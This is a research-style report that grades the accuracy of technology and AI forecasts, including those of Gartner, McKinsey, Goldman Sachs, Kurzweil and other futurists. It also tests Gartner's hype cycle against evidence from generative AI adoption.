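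These totals are a poor measure of how much ordinary companies want AI, because they include both the servers that cloud companies buy and the fees that customers pay to use them. Of the $2.59 trillion in the May figure, only $33 billion, just over 1%, was for AI models themselves. An earlier series was even broader. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast $644 billion of spending on generative AI that year and said that 80% would go on hardware, though the share in its own table was 90%. Most of that hardware was phones and PCs with AI features, which Gartner said consumers were not seeking but would be "forced to purchase". Gartner has published no later figure using the same definition, so the forecast cannot be checked.

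In July 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that customers would spend $14.2 billion on generative AI models that year. A year later, Gartner (2026) put the outcome at $13.0 billion, which makes the forecast about 9% too high. But Gartner's May 2026 table lists $15.5 billion for AI models in 2025, which makes it about 8% too low. Gartner may have defined the two categories differently. The forecast was close to both of Gartner's own figures.

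That count is hard to reconcile with the AI companies' revenues. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) of $100 billion, or about $8.3 billion a month. At that rate, they would take in $28.3 billion, Gartner's July forecast for worldwide spending on generative AI models in 2026, in about three and a half months. Gartner probably counts much of their income, such as subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools, as software. Even so, a reader who took "spending on GenAI models" to mean model makers' revenue would have expected a far smaller market.

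| Forecast | Target year | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2023: over 80% of enterprises have used generative AI | 2026 | 25% of all US firms and 41% of large ones used AI in the past two weeks | Probably right for large firms if any use counts; otherwise wrong |
| Gartner, 2024: at least 30% of projects abandoned | 2025 | 46% of AI trials scrapped | Probably right, but below the base rate |
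| Gartner, 2024: search volume falls 25% | 2026 | Searches rose in 2024; Alphabet's revenue still growing | Very probably wrong, unless searches with AI answers are excluded |
| Gartner, 2024: $5.74 trillion of IT spending | 2025 | $5.58 trillion | Ratio of 1.03 |
| Gartner, 2025: $14.2 billion spent on generative AI models | 2025 | $13.0 billion or $15.5 billion | Ratio of 1.09 or 0.92 |
| Gartner, February 2026: $653 billion for data centre systems | 2026 | About $878 billion expected | Ratio of about 0.74 |

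### McKinsey's trillions and Goldman's 300 million jobs

The best-known numbers on generative AI in 2023 were estimates of its potential. *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, published by McKinsey that June, estimated that the technology could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. McKinsey listed 63 uses in 16 business functions, estimated how much each could save or earn as a share of what companies spend on that function, and added up the results. In customer care, for example, it estimated a gain of 30% to 45% of current costs. The total assumes that companies adopt all 63 uses, and the report gave no date for reaching it.

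In 2017, McKinsey estimated that by about 2055, give or take 20 years, technology could automate half of the activities people are paid for. Its 2023 report moved the midpoint to 2045, with a range from 2030 to 2060.

To reach these dates, the researchers split jobs into about 2,100 activities and judged when machines would match people at the abilities each activity needs. They added time for companies to turn the technology into products, and assumed that companies would buy these only once they cost less than the wages they replaced. Finally, they allowed from under a decade to nearly three decades for adoption to spread. Generative AI mainly changed the estimates of when machines would match people. McKinsey had expected machines to understand ordinary language as well as a typical person in 2027 at the earliest, but now judged that they had done so in 2023. Its estimate of the share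 of working time that existing technology could in theory automate rose from about 50% to between 60% and 70%.

McKinsey's earlier forecast had therefore underestimated how quickly the technology would advance and, to its credit, McKinsey said so. But the new range still spans 30 years, and nobody will be able to show that it is wrong before 2060. The estimate of automation potential also depends on the method used. In 2025, after two more years of rapid progress, McKinsey's figure for the United States was lower, at 57%. The two studies differ in scope and definitions, so the lower figure does not mean that the technology became less capable.

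In March 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They first judged which work activities the technology could do, up to a set level of difficulty, and concluded that about two-thirds of US jobs were exposed to some degree. They then extended the analysis to other countries. The total adds up parts of jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the work of 1.2 billion people, that would come to 300 million full-time jobs without any one person's job being fully automated. For the United States, the economists expected AI to replace the worker in only about 7% of jobs and to assist the worker in most of the rest. The BBC kept the word "equivalent" in its headline but wrote that AI "could replace" the jobs. Goldman gave no date for its estimate, and this report gives no verdict on it, as with McKinsey's estimate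 of trillions of dollars.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Many came from LEAP, a panel that regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

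| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
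| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both test scores, so the typical forecasts were even further off. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months. A buyer who followed the superforecasters would still have had a less accurate forecast than one who followed company leaders.

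Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

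Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a rate between the old and new ones. Todd also extended test scores in a straight line. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a model whose score has doubled from 2% to 4% should later be expected to double from 10% to 20%, rather than rise from 10% to 12%.

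The scoring is limited because Todd chose which forecasts to include, and the conclusion suits his March 2025 argument that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. The misses are also not independent, because a single acceleration could account for most of them. But Todd also reports errors in the other direction, including what now looks like too high a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

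A forecast can also overestimate how fast technology will advance while underestimating how much companies will earn from it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI overtaking people within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it described, and later raised this figure to about 75%. Yet the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

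Sceptics have made larger errors. Luu checked the predictions of Ed Zitron, a widely quoted critic of AI, who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

### Agents, and the gap between ability and use

Most of the forecasters Todd scored correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now. AI's abilities advanced faster than forecast, but its use in ordinary companies grew at a much more familiar pace. By late 2025, 41% of US workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% used it every day. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Among US firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions.

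Gartner has for some time expected companies to catch up on generative AI spending. In October 2024 its analyst John-David Lovelock said that in 2025 technology chiefs would start spending on generative AI beyond trials. In May 2026 he said that companies had "yet to really flex their spending potential" and that 2026 would be the turning point. IDC similarly kept moving its forecast of a rebound in headset sales to the next year, but generative AI is selling extremely well, especially to the companies that build it.

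The next forecasts to be tested are about AI agents. On 1 October 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls.

The 60% figure comes from a survey of intentions. Firms' six-month expectations of using AI have been accurate, but two years is a longer horizon, and the number of organisations with agents would have to more than triple to reach 60%. That is possible because suppliers are adding agents to software that companies already own. Gartner predicted in August 2025 that 40% of business applications would include agents for particular tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. If that happens, a company could deploy an agent by accepting a software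 update, but nobody counts applications in a way that could test the prediction.

The forecast of cancellations is compatible with rapid adoption. A company that starts five agent projects and cancels two has a cancellation rate of 40% but still has three agents in use. The forecast rate is also close to the 46% of AI projects that failed to reach production before generative AI arrived, so it does not imply that agents will fail. A rate well below 40% would be more surprising, and would be better evidence that companies had learned to choose their projects well.

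Both numbers depend on what counts as an agent. In June 2025 Gartner complained that suppliers were relabelling chatbots and older automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. If buyers use the word as loosely as sellers do, some of the 17% have not deployed an agent.

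## The record of futurists and of long-range technology forecasts

Companies will know within a few years whether the forecasts about AI agents were right. Futurists look much further ahead, but the target dates of many of their older forecasts have now passed, and researchers have graded several large collections of them, with very different results. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% or 94% of the time, depending on who graded his forecasts.

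### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn was an American nuclear strategist who began studying the long-term future in the 1960s. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) assessed how many had arrived. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

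The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers". It rated months of human hibernation lowest, followed by the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggested that computing was easier to foresee because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967 and its capabilities were rising, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

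Two later gradings gave similar results. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same 100 forecasts and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close (Hines). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 32 forecasts from the book under a stricter rule about dates and counted 12 successes, or 37.5%.

Whether 45% is a good result depends partly on how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They gave a second list of "less likely" innovations even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities of 17 to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put the first hundred above 83%, which was far too confident. If they had given each forecast a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 from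 giving every forecast a 50% chance.

Daniel Bell chaired the commission whose studies the book drew on. According to American Scientist (1998), he said the aim was to sketch "alternative futures", not to predict. This defence is fair for the scenarios but hard to apply to a list of innovations labelled "very likely".

### Larger collections

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method, affected its accuracy. They used about 300 technology forecasts that they had analysed for the Pentagon. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, which is 18 months for a five-year forecast and six years for a 20-year forecast.

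Only a forecast's method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to its success. About 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about dates, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually.

They also found that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. This seems to conflict with the telework and headset forecasts, nearly all of which expected too much too soon. But researchers can only calculate an error in years for events that have happened, which excludes forecasts of things that still do not exist. All of those were too early, so including them would probably show that forecasts were too early more often than too late.

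Mullins, one of the researchers on that study, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy with longer horizons and a wider range of subjects. The 16 source documents, from the 1960s to 2000, yielded 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, but the team could establish the outcome of only 435. By the 30% rule, 35% of these succeeded. This time the success rate varied little with the horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Forecasts from numerical trends did best again, at 48%, and experts' forecasts did badly, at 16%. But all the experts' forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the low score may reflect that report and its unusually difficult subjects as much as the method.

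The most favourable result comes from the US Army. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored those within their expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

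Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by the end of 2020, anyone in a technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. They ignored how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and politics as well as on technology. They also left out vague forecasts and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made".

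This rule explains much of the gap between their 76% and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons. One of the 81 forecasts, made in 1999 for 2020, was that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks targets for guided weapons. American Predator drones had them by 2001. The forecast counts as entirely true under the Army's rule, but it fails under the 30% rule because it was far too cautious. Over 21 years, that rule requires the event to happen between about 2014 and 2026.

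From the same grades, Kott and Perconti could put accuracy at 76% by the average score, 81% if every forecast that was at least half true counted, or 89% if a forecast only had to point towards research that still looked promising. They ran the Army's main research laboratory, so they had some interest in showing that long-term forecasts are useful for planning research. They acknowledge that they did not count the important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict.

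### Grading Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argues that technology improves exponentially. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. He published a self-assessment, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in October 2010. He has counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct (94%) and, in a separate count, 127 of 147 (86%).

Volunteers were much less generous. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine people graded 172 statements about 2009, and 42% of their assessments were true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, with nearly the same instructions, marked 30% true and 57% false. The choice of graders therefore changed the share marked true by 12 percentage points. The instructions, set out in *Assessing Kurzweil: The Gory Details*, gave Kurzweil's predictions two extra years, until 2011, to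 come true. They told volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, but not to mark statements down for being obvious.

The scores also depended on how Armstrong divided the book into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives a score of 50%, although the second says only that local roads would stay much as they were. If the sentence were graded as one prediction that had to be entirely right, it would score zero.

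In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. About 24% of the assessments rated a statement true or weakly true, and half rated it plainly false. The volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, all about virtual reality or lifelike communication, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the user's eyes. The prediction they rated highest was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil had also expected most meetings to be held remotely by 2019. That was wrong, but it became true for most office workers a few months later.

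Some of Kurzweil's defenders think his predictions are right but about ten years early. If so, most of his statements about 2019 should be true in 2029. The delay would still matter to a business, and Kurzweil would presumably agree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began studying rates of technological change after concluding that many technology companies build what they intended but fail because their timing is wrong.

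Other futurists have also graded themselves kindly. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) checked 107 forecasts for 2025 that Hines and two colleagues had published in 1997. One forecast was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but still rated it "on track". Forecasts of a global currency and of harvesting Antarctic icebergs for water received the same rating. Hines wrote that futurists seldom check their work because much of it belongs to clients, who act on a forecast when they receive it, so few people go back to see how it turned out.

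### Is the record fine or poor?

Holden Karnofsky and Dan Luu both reviewed well-known predictors and reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to answer the objection that nobody can foresee such things. He asked Arb Research to grade predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their science fiction rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Asimov and Clarke got about half of their long-range predictions right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky called this record "fine", but acknowledged that there was no clear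 benchmark and that others might disagree.

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He rated Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, using a list linked from an article that had claimed 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Most predictions by Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, author of *Megatrends*, were too vague to score. Luu attributed the poor results to a habit of applying one big idea to everything and overstating the evidence for it. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

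Luu then added people remembered for good predictions, and acknowledged that this selection was biased. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, which Luu attributed to Yegge's deep knowledge of the industry. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely claims. A perfect score earned this way is weak evidence of forecasting skill, as is the high accuracy of someone who forecasts "no tornado" every day.

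One of Heinlein's predictions shows how Karnofsky's and Luu's scoring methods differ. He wrote that by 2000 "we will know a great deal about how the brain functions", but that nobody would have explained how matter becomes conscious. Karnofsky listed this among Heinlein's better predictions, so it raises the hit rate. Luu did not score vague predictions and would probably have left out the first half, because "a great deal" has no clear threshold. The second half could count, but it was a fairly safe bet because the problem is very hard.

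Leaving out vague predictions can greatly lower a futurist's score, because vague predictions are easier to judge correct. Suppose a futurist makes 50 vague predictions and 50 precise ones. A generous grader accepts 40 of the vague ones, and five of the precise ones come true. The futurist scores 45% on all 100 predictions but only 10% on the precise ones.

| Forecasts | Graders | What counted as right | Share right |
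|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, for 2000 | Eight experts (Albright) | Average rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
| The same 100 | Hines | Clearly happened by 2000 | 49% |
| About 300 technology forecasts | Fye and colleagues | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| 435 forecasts on many subjects | Mullins | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
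| 81 military technologies, for 2020 | Ten Army scientists (Kott and Perconti) | Existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Kurzweil's 172 statements about 2009 | Two groups of volunteers | True or weakly true | 42% and 30% |
| Kurzweil's 105 statements about 2019 | 34 volunteers | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Kurzweil's predictions on a Wikipedia list | Luu | Correct | 7% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, mostly 30 years or more ahead | Arb Research | Correct | About 50%, 50% and 35% |

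Luu and Karnofsky disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly graded different people, with Kurzweil the main exception. Based on the volunteers' results, Karnofsky rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", with forecasts that were too aggressive but included some notable hits.

### Muehlhauser's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the research for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from it. Part of the problem is vague wording, missing data, unstated confidence and the lack of a baseline. A score of 76% for the military forecasts would be impressive if an informed reader in the 1990s would have scored 40%, but worthless if that reader would have scored 80%, and nobody asked such readers at the time. Fye and colleagues and Mullins instead compared their forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser found their way of modelling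 a guess unconvincing.

Muehlhauser also points out that most forecasters had little reason to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check. If they had expected to be graded publicly, they might have chosen different forecasts or stated them more cautiously. It is also hard to tell why one set of forecasts did better than another. Researchers did not assign methods to forecasters at random, so those who used numerical trends may have chosen subjects that were easier to forecast.

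The effect of a longer horizon is similarly uncertain. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by Philip Tetlock, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year before a question closed, but superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This suggests that accuracy does not fall quickly for everyone as the horizon lengthens. However, the questions had clear answers and short horizons, so the result does not show that anyone can forecast 20 years ahead.

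These objections apply most strongly to the overall percentages. Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same people graded all the forecasts by the same rule. The most consistent finding from these comparisons is that computing forecasts did better than others. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all report this, using forecasts from different decades and different grading rules. Computing forecasts may, however, have been easier to get right or more loosely worded.

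### Foreseeing the computer and its use at work

Much of the success in forecasting computing came from predicting that a technology would exist. Mullins uses flying cars to show how this differs from predicting that a technology would be widely used. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. Forecasts about work usually predict widespread use. By the Army scientists' rule, a forecast that soldiers would have augmented reality headsets by 2020 would count as entirely true if an experimental unit had used one, even if the Army never adopted them. A forecast that companies could buy such headsets would also be right, however few they bought.

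The 1997 list that Hines graded contains two forecasts about telework. The first was that computers and telecommunications would merge and that people would shop, vote and work at a distance, which Hines marked "already happening" in 2009. The second was that 40% of the workforce would work outside the traditional office by 2020 or 2025. If that means teleworking at least some of the time, the forecast was about 17 points above the US share of roughly 23% in 2024 and 2025, though the pandemic briefly pushed the share above 40% in 2020. If it means any work outside a traditional office, the forecast was easier to meet, because nurses, drivers and factory workers have never worked in one.

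Hines wrote in 2009 that the equipment for telework was in place but that inertia and an unfamiliar culture would delay its adoption. Toffler and Nilles had recognised much the same decades earlier. Forecasters could extrapolate the price of computing from a long run of data, but they had no comparable data on these obstacles.

TechCast, a long-running project led by William Halal, has reported some success in forecasting adoption. It asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti cite its finding that forecasts ten years ahead were typically off by only one to three years. That would be much more accurate than most of the workplace forecasts, but TechCast graded its own forecasts, apparently by asking experts whether a technology had reached 30%.

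Nor can forecasters count on getting the computing part right, since most of them have recently underestimated what AI would be able to do.

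## The hype cycle tested as a forecast

The hype cycle is Gartner's model of how people misjudge new technologies. Their expectations follow a curve that rises to a peak, collapses and then recovers to a steady level. Gartner marks technologies on the curve to show clients how far each has come. If the pattern were reliable, a company could know that a disappointing technology would eventually be worth buying.

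Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995. By 2005 it was publishing 68 of them, in which more than 300 analysts assessed over 1,600 technologies, according to the legal news site Out-Law. Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* advertises more than 130. The best-known hype cycle covers emerging technologies and comes out every August. The 2024 edition included 25 technologies (Gartner, 2024).

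### Phases, axes and labels

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, set out the phases for clients and gave rough adoption levels for most of them:

| Phase | What happens | Share of potential customers who have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, but usually only prototypes exist | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups multiply, while most companies only watch | Almost none |
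| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close | Under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear, and companies learn where the technology works | Rises from under 5% to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream companies adopt | About 30% and rising |

Linden and Fenn labelled the vertical axis "visibility" and the horizontal axis "maturity". Gartner has since changed both. In its *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), a Chinese-language report on AI agents, the vertical axis measures expectations and the horizontal axis relates them to proven value over time. A technology that fails in public is highly visible but inspires low expectations, so it would sit high on the old vertical axis and low on the new one.

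Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. Linden and Fenn explained that in the early phases the position depends more on hype than on maturity, because little is known about maturity. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* lists stock market activity, media mentions and clients' enquiries among the evidence. A technology can have several positions at once, as in 2003, when speech recognition was on the slope for call centres but in the trough for desktop computers.

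Gartner labels each technology on the chart with the number of years it expects the technology to take to reach the plateau: under two, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. The label is the part of the chart that anyone can check, and combined with the 30% mark it amounts to a dated forecast. The forecast's weak point is that Gartner has to decide who a technology's potential customers are.

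Gartner's general statements about speed are less useful, because almost any technology that eventually succeeds will fit one of the ranges given. Linden and Fenn gave normal technologies five to eight years to cross the whole curve, fast ones two to four, and slow ones one or two decades. In its 2026 description, Gartner says that crossing often takes three to five years, while its analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that it can take 10 to 30.

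### Where the trough comes from

The curve combines two simpler ones. The first is a burst of excitement that rises and dies away, shaped like a bell. The second is the S-shaped curve that many technologies follow as they mature, with slow progress at first, then rapid progress, then a levelling off. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, wrote this down for technologies that come out of scientific research. They measured the excitement by the number of research papers published each year and the maturity by the number of patents:

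C(t) = k ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

H(t) = N(t) + p × C(t − t*)

C is the total number of papers published by time t. It grows at rate r towards a limit k and reaches half of k at t₀. N is the rate at which C grows, which gives the bell. The second term is the S-curve, which has the same shape as C because Campani and Vaglio assumed that inventors draw on all the research published so far. It starts t* later than C, and p sets its height.

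The trough appears only if the delay between the rise in papers and the rise in patents is long enough. When Campani and Vaglio tested the formula on OLEDs, the light-emitting materials used in many phone screens, papers took off in 1990 and patents in 1995, and there was no trough. They wrote that researchers had so far had little success confirming Gartner's curve experimentally. They also noted, citing Steinert and Leifer (2010), that papers and patents are different things, so the heights of their curves cannot be compared directly. The depth of the trough therefore depends partly on the scale chosen for each curve.

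The formula also shows why a trough is hard to interpret. In the following example, excitement peaks at a height of 1 and maturity levels off at 0.5, the proportions Campani and Vaglio used. The growth rate r is 1 a year.

| Years after excitement peaks | Matures with no delay | Matures after four-year delay | Never matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
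| 4 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

Two years after the peak, expectations stand at 0.48 for a technology that will recover and 0.42 for one that will disappear. No survey of expectations is precise enough to distinguish the two. The gap is clear by year four, but all of it comes from the S-curve, so an observer would have done better to ignore the excitement and measure from the start whether the product was improving and people were using it.

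Gartner's curve has no branch for the technologies in the last column. Linden and Fenn did discuss failures in their text, describing "ghost" technologies, which work but attract too few users, and "extinct" ones, which a competitor overtakes. Gartner's charts also have a symbol for technologies it expects to become obsolete before the plateau, and Gartner acknowledges in its current description that "some fall off along the way". But the line always recovers, and Linden and Fenn wrote that the model leads people to expect that most technologies will "inevitably" go through the pattern.

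### How many technologies follow the curve

Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed past hype cycles himself after finding no useful review of them. His *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) tracked more than 200 technologies through about 20 years of Gartner's emerging technologies charts. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "Not that well." More than 50 of the technologies appeared only once, about a fifth vanished without reaching wide use, and several other important technologies never appeared on the charts.

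The first chart, from 1995, has examples of each kind of outcome. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people rarely remark on it. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed close to maturity but took decades more to reach it. Eight years after the 1995 chart, speech recognition on office desktops was back in the trough.

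Some of Mullany's findings are less damaging to the hype cycle than they look. The emerging technologies chart is a small selection from Gartner's many charts, so a technology that drops out may have moved to a specialised one. A single appearance doesn't prove a failed forecast, but about a quarter of the technologies appeared only once, so the chart never showed them moving along the curve. Linden and Fenn had also warned that the fastest technologies, such as text messaging, are difficult to spot in advance. That is a fair explanation for the technologies the chart missed, but clients would particularly have wanted to hear about those.

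The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Together, these figures imply that about half of all technologies enter the trough. Of every 100 technologies, roughly 20 would follow Gartner's curve, 30 would fall and stay down, and 50 would do something else, such as spreading steadily without a slump. These numbers are rough because someone has to decide when disappointment is deep enough to count as a trough.

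At least one study found much more support for the model. Truong (2025) reports in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that Kaivo-oja examined 151 emerging technologies in 2020 and found that most moved through all five stages before they were widely accepted. That is hard to reconcile with The Economist's one in five, and Truong does not explain how the study identified the stages. The method matters because Gartner's analysts can only place a technology somewhere on the curve, so a researcher who uses their placements as data will find technologies moving along it whether or not expectations actually rose and fell. A fair test needs an independent measure, such as sales, searches or patents.

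Steinert and Leifer looked at 46 energy and utility technologies that Gartner charted between 2003 and 2009. Seven years is a short window, because even a normal technology needs five to eight years to cross the curve. In 2016 Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's data for evidence of hype cycles and reported inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers add peaks and disappointments to existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

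### Generative AI on the curve

Generative AI is the best current test of the hype cycle, because Gartner has charted it every year and there is plenty of independent data on it. It first appeared on the emerging technologies chart in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner placed it at the peak in 2023 and just past the peak in 2024. Security World Market's *The hype cycle for AI now goes beyond Gen AI* reports that it entered the trough on the 2025 AI chart. Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak that year.

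In July 2026, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* described large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the most mature technology on its chart. Gartner expected generative AI assistants and applications to reach the plateau "soon". Its public summary of its October 2026 AI chart gives no position for generative AI as a whole.

| Date | Gartner chart | Position of generative AI |
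|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Emerging technologies | First appearance |
| 2023 | AI; emerging technologies | Peak |
| 2024 | AI; emerging technologies | Just past the peak |
| 2025 | AI | Entering the trough |
| July 2026 | Generative AI | Assistants and applications close to the plateau |

In 2023 Gartner published two different estimates of how long generative AI would take to reach the plateau. Neowin's *Generative AI has reached the peak of inflated expectations* reports two to five years on the emerging technologies chart, or 2025 to 2028. MarTech's *What does the future hold for genAI?* reports five to ten years on the AI chart, or 2028 to 2033. The two ranges span eight years and overlap only in 2028.

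The shorter forecast looks right. By the end of 2025, 41% of US workers were using generative AI for work, above the 30% mark. They may have passed 30% before the summer of 2025, in which case even the shorter forecast was slightly too slow. Among US firms, 25% were using AI of any kind in November 2026, and the share would reach 30% in 2027 if it kept growing at the past year's rate. The longer forecast can be right only under a stricter definition of the plateau. Linden and Fenn wrote that on the plateau people accept a technology's real-world benefits as proven, and nine in ten executives still report no effect on productivity.

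Generative AI's placement in the trough fits the evidence less well. In *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) checked it against public data on venture capital investment, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. If people were losing faith in generative AI, these should have been falling. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an account from one of the researchers' own universities, reports that investment and use grew and that only media attention fluctuated. Website traffic did dip between May and September 2023, but the researchers suspected that university holidays were the cause.

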